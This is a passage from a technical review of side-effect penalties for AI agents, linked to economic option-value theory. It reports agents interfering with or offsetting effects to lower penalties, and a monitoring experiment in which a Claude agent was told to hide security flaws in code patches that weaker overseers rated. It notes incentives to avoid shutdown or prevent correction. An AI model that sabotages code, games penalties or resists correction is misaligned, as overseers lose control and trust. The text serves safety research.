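With no extra reward, the agent broke the vase in every episode. The return-to-start bonus prevented this, because the agent could complete the task without doing anything irreversible. The bonus made no difference in the other three worlds, where the agent lost it whatever it did and so took the quickest route. The exact future-task reward removed every side effect wherever the researchers could calculate it, but the calculation ran out of memory with three coins.

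The approximate version uses a small neural network to estimate how quickly the agent could reach a sample of goal states. It removed 78% of the side effects in the box world, about 74% with two coins and 65% with three. These worlds are tiny, and the decline suggests that the quality of the estimate matters a great deal in larger ones.

Random events also make side effects harder to score. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not stop the person that one time, and should not break the vase itself the other nine. To do this, it must compare its results with what would have happened this time without it, rather than with an average. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

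### A larger test world

When Wainwright and Eckersley released SafeLife in 2019, they wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli worked on this problem a year later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

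The agent had only one extra goal, which nobody designed. It first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, and the extra goal was to make that number as large as possible. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do this from different states. It then trained on the real task with a penalty for changing that ability.

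The researchers compared it with an agent trained with the same standard algorithm but no penalty, and with one penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state. They counted damage to existing green patterns as side effects.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Penalty on every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
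| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so a penalty on changed cells is close to the hidden score itself. This helps to explain why that penalty did so well on side effects. AUP's advantage was clearest when the world changed by itself, with new cells appearing at random. There, the agent penalized for changed cells wandered erratically and usually achieved nothing, while AUP did better than the unpenalized agent both at the task and at avoiding side effects.

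The researchers also saw AUP agents move crates and later put them back at little cost. They prove a result that explains this. If an agent can surely get from one state to another in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the most it can achieve from the two states differs by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.97, the value used in these experiments, a change that takes five steps to make and five to undo can alter what is attainable for any goal by at most 4.7, compared with an upper limit of 33.3 for all changes. Changes that can be quickly reversed therefore have little effect on what is attainable for any goal, including goals the designer never thought of.

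The method was sensitive to its settings. Raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using four or eight extra goals gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what happened in the small grids, and the researchers could not fully explain this result. When they replaced the learned number with a random combination of the pixels, side effects hardly fell in the task of removing red cells but fell by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells.

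These results support AUP as a practical way to reduce damage in a fairly complicated game, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind it. AUP agents sometimes learned the task faster than unpenalized ones, so the researchers suspected that the penalty was also guiding the agents towards the task. This would be welcome, but it has little to do with preserving options.

### Setting the penalty weight from observed harm

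In every experiment so far, the researchers had to find λ by trial. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, instead adjusts it according to how often the agent does harm. The method keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores of any kind, such as ratings from other language models. If $q_i(s,a)$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

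$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

The agent picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each action, someone or something reports the harm $\ell_t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions offset the increase from one harmful action, so λ has no net change when one action in twenty is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the default action is harmless and that at least one overseer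 scores every other action differently from it.

The experimenters tested the method on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half the time, they secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

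| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of hidden flaws stayed close to the target or below it, but with a 5% target the agent solved only about half as many problems as it did without oversight. Its solve rate was just 2.3 percentage points higher than when it always chose the least thorough patch. The trade-off was better in a text adventure with ratings for unethical choices. With a 10% target, the violation rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the reward fell only from 54 to 49.

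These two tests support the method of setting λ, but they provide little evidence about whether lost options are the right thing to penalize, because a reviewer's suspicion of a patch doesn't measure what anyone can still do afterwards. Overman and Bayati used attainable values as the scores in a closer comparison with AUP, set in a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both agents harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, the one with an adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the one with a fixed weight earned 62. In winter, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row.

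The method can't learn from a harm until it has happened and somebody has noticed it. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. Raising λ after the only copy of a database is gone doesn't bring the data back, which limits the method's use for the most serious irreversible damage.

### Reversibility scores for software agents

Agents that use software tools have renewed interest in the simpler question of whether someone can undo an action. An agent can sometimes learn the answer from experience. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites work by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), whose agents estimate reversibility from the order in which they observe events. If an agent regularly sees intact vases before broken ones and never after, breaking a vase is probably irreversible.

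With software tools, a designer can also specify how reversible each call is. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that scores tool calls between 0 and 1 before a language-model agent carries them out. A call that another tool can exactly reverse keeps its full score. If another tool can only compensate for it, the score falls by the share that would be lost, so a 30% loss reduces a score of 1 to 0.7. A call that is reversible only under a certain condition scores 0 once that condition no longer holds. A call also scores 0 if it permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system. Used alone, this score has the same fault as the unreachability penalty, because an irreversible call scores 0 whether it destroys one record or a million.

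*Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the same kind of classification to an agent's actions when users change their instructions mid-task, the situation lost-option scoring is meant for. Some of the agent's earlier actions may conflict with the new request. Those that changed nothing need no repair, and the agent can exactly undo some others. The rest either take extra effort or resources to compensate for or leave a permanent conflict. If an agent can freely take back 80% of its actions in a task, it can expect at least 10 of the other kinds among 50 actions.

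A better model or plan can't make an irreversible tool reversible, according to the same paper. The designer can add a cancel function or put the irreversible steps last. A penalty on lost options gives the agent a reason to use the reversible version of a tool where one exists, but someone has to build that version first.

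## Temporary, repaired and permanent damage compared

A room with one lamp and one vase is enough to make the measures disagree. The lamp is on or off and the vase is intact or broken, which gives four possible states. At the start the lamp is on and the vase is intact, and both stay that way if the agent does nothing. The agent needs one step to flip the switch and one step to break the vase. Suppose it does one of three things over four steps:

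- **Permanent break:** the agent breaks the vase at step 1, and nobody can mend it.
- **Dark room:** the agent switches the lamp off at step 1 and back on at step 4, so the room is dark for three steps.
- **Mendable break:** the agent breaks the vase at step 1. It could mend the vase in five steps, but it hasn't done so when the episode ends.

The simplest score counts how many features differ from the do-nothing baseline. At the end, the count is 1 for the permanent break, 0 for the dark room and 1 for the mendable break. Summed over the four steps, the totals are 4, 3 and 4, respectively.

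Relative reachability without a discount depends only on which states the agent can still reach. From the baseline it could reach all four. After the permanent break it can reach only the two with a broken vase, so the average loss is 2/4 = 0.5. The dark room and the mendable break leave all four states reachable, so they score 0.

With a reachability discount of 0.9, a state $n$ steps away has a reachability of $0.9^n$. An intact vase is five steps away from the mendable break, so its reachability is $0.9^5$, or about 0.590. The total includes only losses of reachability, so a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing to it.

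| State to reach | From the baseline | After the permanent break | While the lamp is off | After the mendable break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.590 |
| Lamp off, vase intact | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Lamp on, vase broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Lamp off, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Total loss** | | **1.9** | **0.19** | **0.778** |

Dividing by the four states gives the penalty for one step: 0.475 for the permanent break, 0.0475 for the dark room and 0.1945 for the mendable break. The vase stays broken for four steps and the lamp stays off for three, so the total penalties are 4 × 0.475 = 1.9 for the permanent break, 3 × 0.0475 = 0.1425 for the dark room and 4 × 0.1945 = 0.778 for the mendable break.

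| Score | Permanent break | Dark room | Mendable break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Features changed, summed over steps | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Relative reachability at the end, no discount | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, discounted and summed | 1.9 | 0.1425 | 0.778 |

Counting features gives the two broken vases the same score, although someone could mend one of them. Undiscounted reachability treats the mendable vase as if someone had already mended it. Only the last row puts all three episodes in a plausible order, which depends only on how long each change lasts and how long it takes to undo. In this room, the penalty per step for a change that takes $n$ steps to undo is $1 - 0.9^n$ times the penalty for a permanent one, or 10% for the lamp and 41% for the mendable vase.

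The 41% results from a discount factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0.99, it would be about 5%. With 0.9, a vase that took twenty steps to mend would incur 88% of the penalty for one that nobody could mend. By choosing the discount factor, the designer therefore decides how slow a repair can be before the damage counts as nearly permanent, and the formula provides no basis for that decision.

The dark room scores 0.1425 whether it is an empty storeroom or an operating theatre with a surgeon at work, because the calculation does not include what the light is for. Giving some states more weight than others, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested, hardly helps. Even if the designer put all the weight on the starting state, the penalty for the dark room would be 0.1 a step, or 0.3 in total, compared with 4 for the permanent break. The weight multiplies the delay in getting the light back, which is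 one step in either room.

If the state included the patient, lost-option scoring would count a death, but suffering that ends would still add almost nothing to the penalty, as on the hospital ward. Counting changed features at every step can do better if somebody knows that this lamp needs a large weight.

### Interfering with other people's changes

When the agent in the dark room switched the lamp back on, its final-state score fell to zero. That score seems fair, but a penalty can also reward an agent for restoring things it should have left alone.

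Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a small simulated sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right, and a hungry customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can reach it just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as damage, because nobody can restore the sushi once it is eaten.

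Agents with this baseline took the sushi away from the customer, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, which was worse than an agent with no penalty. That agent scored 0.8 because it usually left the sushi alone.

This is *interference*, in which the agent reduces its penalty by stopping an event it did not cause. Both do-nothing baselines remove the incentive, because the customer also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing. The agent also left the sushi alone under the older unreachability penalty, but only because it could not get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

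Krakovna and colleagues formally defined the incentive to interfere in 2020. Suppose the agent receives only the reward for avoiding side effects, with no task reward. It has an incentive to interfere if any policy then earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing.

Their simplest example has two states, which could stand for a full plate and an empty one. By default the food disappears and never comes back, but the agent can keep it on the plate. Let $F(0)$ be the chance that the next task needs the food and $F(1)$ the chance that it needs the empty plate. If the agent gets a plain bonus for being able to do future tasks, it will keep the food whenever

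$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

At γ = 0.99, the agent would let someone eat only if tasks that need an empty plate were at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need the food. In a version of the restaurant where the agent had to walk further to take the sushi, an agent with the plain bonus took the sushi in every episode, while an agent whose bonus was limited to what it could have achieved by default never did. With estimated bonuses, the first agent took the sushi 0.64 times per episode and the second 0.05 times.

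Tidying up can also be interference. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later work, the same problem they found with their database table. Under a do-nothing baseline, the file should contain that work.

### Undoing one's own work

The do-nothing baseline works badly on a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. The episode lasts 20 steps, long enough for the agent to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

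*Offsetting* means undoing one's own effects to reduce the penalty. Agents with the discounted version of relative reachability did this and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

Saving a vase can reduce reachability. Suppose the vase in the room with the lamp would have broken permanently if the agent hadn't saved it. States with a broken vase are now one step further away than they would have been. At a discount of 0.9, the agent receives a penalty of 0.0475 for every step that the vase stays intact, and it can end the penalty by letting the vase break.

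Without a discount, the penalty is zero because the agent could still break the vase. In the 2018 experiments, the agent using undiscounted relative reachability did leave the vase safely off the belt. Taking it off was reversible and therefore not penalized, so the agent had nothing to offset. This worked only when the penalty counted losses of reachability alone. If gains count too, saving the vase is heavily penalized, because it makes states reachable that otherwise would not have been. In the room with the lamp, the penalty for saving the vase would be 0.5 per step even without a discount.

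The stepwise inaction baseline also prevents offsetting. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, and putting it back does not cancel that penalty. However, good repairs do not cancel earlier penalties either.

The shopping trip in which the wind can knock over a vase comes from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. The damage happens some time after the agent opens the door, so the penalty has to use *inaction rollouts*. It compares a model's predictions of what would happen if the agent opened the door and then did nothing more, and if it never opened the door.

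The vase breaks in the first prediction, so the agent is penalized for it as soon as it opens the door. That penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. One step later, the baseline includes both the open door and the vase that is about to fall, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent still has a reason to close the door.

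The mendable vase in the room with the lamp gives the same result. With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.1945 when it breaks the vase and none while the vase stays broken. Mending the vase would add a penalty of 0.0475, because the agent would again be one step away from a broken vase.

The rollouts also cause a problem for any agent that plans to repair what it disturbs. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can jump in such a prediction but can't plan its landing, because the prediction includes no actions after the jump. By the same logic, a plumbing robot that turns off the water for ten minutes would be penalized as if it had left the house without water. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent would do next instead. The robot would then get credit for turning the water back on before it had done so, which is a mistake if someone switches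 the robot off halfway through the job.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Because the agent's actions are compared with a crash, it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

The table compares the three cases under relative reachability that counts only losses. The first two columns are experimental results, and the last follows from the reasoning about the door.

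| Baseline | Customer's sushi | Rescued vase | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it | Leaves it in safety | Closes it |
| Inaction, with a discount | Leaves it alone | Puts it back on the belt | Closes it |
| Inaction, no discount | Leaves it alone | Leaves it in safety | Closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Leaves it in safety | Leaves it open |

The undiscounted version with an inaction baseline gets everything right, but it also gave a score of 0 to both the dark room and the repairable break. It avoids bad offsetting by ignoring every change the agent could reverse, so a designer who wants to penalize temporary or repairable damage can't use it. It also gives the agent no reason to leave its off-switch alone, since it counts only losses.

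### Which effects an agent should undo

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only closing the door is desirable. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by how each effect relates to the task. The agent may undo the door's opening, which was a means of getting to the shop, but it should not undo the vase's rescue, which was the purpose of the task.

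The problem arises because designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. They don't reward the consequences that made the task worth doing, because any task that isn't simple has too many to list. The agent therefore gets no reward for keeping the vase intact, and the penalty counts the intact vase as a deviation like any other.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. The agent could receive a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact. In the room with the lamp, the penalty for keeping a rescued vase is 0.0475λ a step, so the reward exceeds the penalty for any λ below about 21.

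Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

- The states that follow success can contain side effects of their own. A reward that is large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore those side effects.
- Many tasks have no single moment of completion, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit.
- An agent that goes on earning after the job is finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

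The last objection seems the most serious, since the designer would be adding the very incentive that attainable utility was meant to remove.

A designer could also reset the do-nothing baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for the vase, doing nothing means leaving the vase where it is, so keeping it safe adds no further penalty. This works only if rewards are rare and each one marks a finished task.

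Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a task with a clear goal, the agent would be free to undo anything except what the goal state directly causes. An arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase unbroken", so the agent must leave the vase alone. It may close the shop door, because no arrow runs from "agent at the shop" to "door open".

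A rule this simple would also stop the agent from undoing harmful results of completing its task. If the task is to light a fire and the fire fills the next room with smoke, the smoke is a consequence of the goal, so the agent couldn't open a window to clear it. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the rule to tasks without a clear goal, and describe offsetting as an unsolved problem.

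### The price of a repair

An agent that can repair damage still has to decide whether to cause it. Two additions extend the wild land example, in which waiting for the news was worth 8 and developing for good was worth 7, to cover this decision. Suppose the planner can later turn developed land back into wild land at a cost of $k$. Suppose also that development causes the neighbours an interim loss $L$, from noise and dust, whatever the planner decides later.

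If the wild land proves to be worth 10, the planner restores it and gets $10 - k$. If it proves to be worth nothing, the planner keeps the development and gets 6. Developing now is therefore worth

$$(1 - L) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - k) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 9 - \tfrac{k}{2} - L$$

This is more than 8, the value of waiting, only if

$$\frac{k}{2} + L < 1$$

The repair cost counts at half because the planner pays it only if the news favours wild land, which happens half the time. The neighbours bear the interim loss every time, so it counts in full.

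| Repair cost $k$ | Interim loss $L$ | $k/2 + L$ | Value of developing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | Develop |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.2 | Develop |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7.9 | Wait |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.8 | Wait |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | Wait |

With $k = 0$ and $L = 1.2$, the planner can undo everything for free but should still wait, because the neighbours would be harmed before it did so. A penalty only for lost options would not count that harm.

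If the repair cost $k$ is above 4, restoring the land is never worthwhile, because the planner would get less than the 6 that the development yields. Developing now is then worth $7 - L$, just as if repair were impossible. The charge for damage that is hard to undo therefore rises from 0 to 2 as $k$ rises from 0 to 4, and then stays at 2, the whole value of the lost option. The interim loss is added in every case. Lost options, repair cost and interim loss are separate terms, and a designer can't make up for omitting one by raising another.

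Discounted relative reachability combines the first two, but it measures only the time a repair takes. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues suggested adding a term for the cost of the repair to the formula.

*Revisable by Design* counts repair as a separate cost. When a user changes the instructions, the cost of adapting is the cost of compensating for earlier actions, such as the fee for cancelling a ticket, plus the work the agent has to throw away. This total leaves out interim loss. If an agent sends a wrong email and then a correction, the total includes the correction but not the effects of what the recipient did in between.

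Repair costs also explain why Mäler found that the irreversibility effect can reverse. Suppose a planner can restore any amount of land at a fixed price per unit. Expecting better information may then lead the planner to develop more or less today, depending on how much the planner would have developed anyway. The fixed price limits the loss from developing too much, which makes it safer to develop before the information arrives. If the cost instead starts at zero and changes smoothly with the amount restored, Mäler finds that the irreversibility effect always holds. Mäler suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty over climate change is a reason to cut emissions more or less now.

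The planner can often influence the repair cost too. *Irreversibility and Restoration in Natural Resource Development* (Zhao and Zilberman, 1999) lets the developer choose the degree of irreversibility, which earlier models held fixed. Similarly, an agent that has to get into a sealed cabinet could unscrew the back or saw through it. A carpenter can repair the cabinet in either case, so undiscounted reachability gives the agent no reason to prefer unscrewing, but a charge for the repair cost does.

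### Whether a replica counts as a repair

All these sums assume that restored land is as good as land that nobody ever touched. Suppose it is worth less by some amount $r$. The condition for developing now becomes

$$\frac{k + r}{2} + L < 1$$

With a repair cost of 1 and an interim loss of 0.3, the planner should develop if the restoration is perfect. If the restored land is worth 9.5 instead of 10, the left-hand side rises from 0.8 to 1.05, and the planner should wait. A small doubt about the repair's quality can therefore reverse the decision.

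Some of the shortfall may be physical, such as a visible crack in a mended vase. In *Faking Nature*, the philosopher Robert Elliot argues that a shortfall can remain even when nobody could detect a difference. He imagines a company that wants to mine sand dunes and promises to rebuild them exactly as they were. The company accepts that the dunes are valuable in themselves but says the loss is only temporary. Elliot calls this the "restoration thesis" and rejects it because part of a wild place's value lies in how it came to exist.

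The argument rests on comparisons with art. Suppose the local council wants to lay a sewer where a fragile sculpture stands in someone's garden, and offers to replace the sculpture with a copy that no expert could tell from the original. The owner might think the copy better than nothing but would hardly accept it as full compensation. Someone promised a Vermeer for their birthday would also have reason to be disappointed if they received a perfect replica of a lost one.

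The dispute is over whether an object's value can depend on its history as well as its present condition. An engineer might reply that two things alike in every detail must have the same value, but Elliot answers that this assumes history doesn't matter. The loss also doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. If someone secretly replaced a real Vermeer with a replica, the owner would have lost something valuable without knowing it.

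Elliot concedes that being natural doesn't make something good, since diseases are natural, and that turning a barren landscape into a richer one may be an improvement. Elliot also grants that a restored forest is worth far more than a plastic one, and that a mine could still be justified because the value restoration can't recover is only one consideration among many. In terms of the land example, Elliot argues that $r$ is greater than zero but leaves open how large it is.

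Andrew Light, in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with forgery but draws from Elliot's paper a reason to judge two forms of restoration separately. In one of Elliot's examples, cleaning a polluted river so that fish can return repairs harm already done. In another, the mining company promises restoration in advance as a reason to let it do the harm. An impact penalty that gives full credit for repairs puts an agent in the company's position, because the agent can count on that credit when it decides whether to break something.

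In the room with the lamp, the measures account for an object's origin only if the designer includes it in the state. Suppose nobody can mend the vase, but the agent can make a perfect copy in five steps. If the state records whether a vase of this kind is on the table, the penalty for breaking it is 0.778, the same as for the mendable break. If the state records whether the original vase is on the table, the break is permanent and the penalty is 1.9.

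The designer needs to record the history only of things whose history matters to someone, such as a grandmother's vase. A drinking glass from a set of twelve can be replaced without loss. Attainable utility offers the designer a similar choice through the goals it includes. A copy of the vase would serve the goal of holding flowers as well as the original did, but not the goal of keeping the vase that belonged to the family.

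Asking the owner to report damage wouldn't settle the matter, because an owner who doesn't know the vase has been replaced with a copy won't report it. An agent that gets credit for repairs and is penalized only for complaints would do best to replace the vase before anyone comes home.

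## Whether the economic argument applies to AI agents

Arrow and Fisher's argument carries over to an AI agent if each part has a counterpart. The uncertain value corresponds to what people want from the agent, the news to a correction of its goal, and the irreversible step to the side effect. In 2019, Turner and colleagues described goal-setting as a repeated game between an agent and the designers who correct its reward. The agent should score well on the correct reward over the whole game, including the rounds before anyone has specified that reward.

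*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this game into a mathematical model. The agent starts with a range of possible goals, each with a probability, and a person tells it the true one at a random moment. The agent's expected score is the reward it collects before it is told, averaged over the possible goals, plus what it can still achieve for the true goal afterwards.

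If the chance of a correction is the same number $p$ at every step, the agent can behave as well as possible before the correction by maximizing

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,E\left[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V_R^*(s_i)\right]$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward over the possible goals, $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, and $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the agent would have reached under a default policy, such as doing nothing. $V_R^*(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve for goal $R$ from state $s$. The agent also discounts later rewards by an extra factor of $1-p$. The second term has the form of an impact penalty, with $p/(1-p)$ as the penalty weight λ. If the correction takes 100 steps on average, $p$ is 0.01 and the weight is about 0.01, and if it takes two steps, the weight is 1.

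In 2019, Turner and colleagues loosely interpreted λ, the penalty's weight, as the designer's doubt about the stated reward. In the 2022 model, that doubt determines the range of possible goals, and the weight depends only on how soon a correction is likely. As the expected wait for a correction grows without limit, the weight falls to zero, however unsure the designer is.

The researchers tested the idea in two of the small grid worlds, one with a crate and one with a pacing worker. They corrected each agent at step 10 and scored it on 1,000 random goals. In the crate world, an agent trained with attainable utility preservation (AUP) scored higher than an unpenalized agent on 78% of the goals. In the worker world it scored higher on only 49%, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They drew the test goals the same way as AUP's extra goals, which probably helped AUP. They didn't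 derive AUP, or any other existing penalty, from the model. The model supports penalizing lost ability in general, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use or whether to count gains.

### How likely a correction has to be

Suppose an agent manages the wild land from the earlier example, where developing now is worth 7, and waiting is worth 8 with the news and 6 without it. With probability $c$, the owner tells the agent before the later decision whether the wild land is worth 10 or 0. The value of waiting is then

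$$8c + 6(1-c) = 6 + 2c$$

An agent that expects no correction values waiting at 6. The right penalty for developing is therefore $2c$, the amount by which this agent undervalues waiting.

| Chance of a timely correction, $c$ | Value of waiting | Right charge | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | Develop |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 0.5 | Develop |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 | Wait |
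| 1 | 8 | 2 | Wait |

Waiting is better only if $c$ is above one half. If the owner has a one in ten chance each day of correcting the agent, the chance of a correction within $n$ days is $1 - 0.9^n$, which first exceeds one half at $n = 7$. The agent should therefore wait if the later decision is seven days away, but develop at once if it is six days away.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, gives another way to calculate the same charge, as the expected loss when the decision-maker would reverse the decision but can't. Half of all corrections reveal that the wild land is worth 10, and an agent that has already developed it then loses 4, so the charge is $c \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2c$. If nobody will ever correct the agent, the charge is zero. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, a 2017 article on strategy in the effective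 altruism movement, also concludes that reversibility has no value when there is no way to learn more.

If the agent has no prospect of being corrected, the option argument gives no reason for a surcharge, but the agent should still count the expected damage. Suppose the wild land has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average value is 8. An agent whose reward leaves out wild land compares 7 for developing now with 6 for developing later, and develops now. It should have left the land wild, since 8 is more than 7, and it needs a charge of 2 to make up for the missing damage. If correction were certain, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, which is 1.2 more than without correction. If the probability of correction is c, the full charge is therefore $2 + 1.2c$, where only the second term comes from the chance to learn.

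### Whether an impact penalty is a shadow tax

Fisher and Hanemann's shadow tax corrects a decision-maker who ignores future news. An agent trained on a fixed reward does this, because its training doesn't account for the possibility that the designers may change the reward next week. A charge of $2c$ would lead it to the right decision about the land. But an impact penalty usually also has to account for damage that the designer left out of the reward. In the last example, it has to include the 2 as well as the $1.2c$.

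The tax also depends on what people might want to reverse, while reachability depends on what the agent can reverse. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, illustrate the difference with a steel mill on the edge of a lake. Someone could later convert the mill into a bowling alley that doesn't pollute, but building the mill is economically irreversible if the conversion would never be worth its cost. Relative reachability without a discount would not penalize the mill, but it would penalize the loss of the lake's trout even if nobody had any use for them.

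Another difference is that the planner benefits from the news. An agent maximizing a fixed reward does not, because a correction replaces the goal it is pursuing. Its penalty is more like a tax on a developer who doesn't care about forests. The 2022 model avoids this problem because its agent wants to serve the true goal from the beginning and can't affect when it learns that goal. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment an agent may prevent people from correcting it, to keep pursuing its present goal. The chance of correction would then depend on the agent, whereas the planner could not stop the botanists from studying the forest.

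### Learning that comes only from acting

The economic argument assumes that new information arrives whether or not the planner develops the land. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, examined the opposite case, in which development itself produces the information, as with the oil company's test well. Miller and Lad independently made the same point that year. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, though they thought such cases were unusual for wild land.

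They added that the answer depends on how much development it takes to learn. In Freeman's model, any development at all reveals everything. Suppose this is true of the wild land, and the agent develops a small share ε of it today. That share is worth 7ε and the rest is worth 8(1 − ε), because the agent will know what to do with it. The total is 8 − ε. Developing a hundredth of the land is therefore worth 7.99, compared with 7 for developing all of it and 6 for leaving it alone. Here, learning by acting justifies a small trial but not clearing the whole area.

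This matters more for AI agents than for forests, because designers often discover a faulty reward by watching what the agent does. The owner of a hundred vases may not think to mention them until the robot breaks one. The correction can then protect the other ninety-nine, but it comes too late if the owner had only one vase. In the 2022 model, however, the timing of the correction doesn't depend on anything the agent does. In practice, if a heavy penalty keeps an agent idle, its designers may not discover that the reward is faulty.

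However, Graham-Tomasi's 1993 survey, *Quasi-Option Value*, suggests that people will often learn more from a resource they conserve, which strengthens the case for caution. For example, a researcher can't study the contents of a deleted file.

An agent may also be able to get the information by asking the owner. If the owner always knows the answer, asking about the wild land raises the value of the best plan from 7 to 8, so the agent should ask if interrupting the owner reduces that value by less than 1.

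### When doing nothing is irreversible

Suppose a robot sees a box of papers about to be shredded. Moving the box aside would take work worth 1. The papers are equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to their owner, and storing them permanently would cost 6. If no more information about their value will arrive, the papers aren't worth keeping, because their expected value is 5, and moving the box would waste 1.

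Suppose there is a probability $c$ that the owner will say what the papers are worth. If the owner does, the robot can keep them when they are worth 10, for a gain of 4, and throw them away otherwise. Moving the box is worth $2c - 1$, so the robot should move it if $c$ is above one half. These are the same figures as for the wild land, but here the charge of $2c$ should apply to doing nothing.

The usual penalties don't include that charge. With a stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, as Turner and colleagues intended. AUP would even penalize the robot for moving the box, because saving the papers changes how well the robot could achieve any goal that involves them. A starting-state baseline would count the shredded papers as a loss, but it also led an agent to take a customer's sushi.

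Fisher and Hanemann (1986) call this kind of mistake a "sin of omission". Their example is a lake that takes in pollution while the authorities decide whether to build a treatment plant. If the authorities wait too long, another species may replace the trout, which may not recover even when the water is clean again. Fisher and Hanemann call a period *critical* if authorities who don't act during it expect that acting later will never be worthwhile. News that arrives after a critical period is useless to authorities who did nothing, so the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting.

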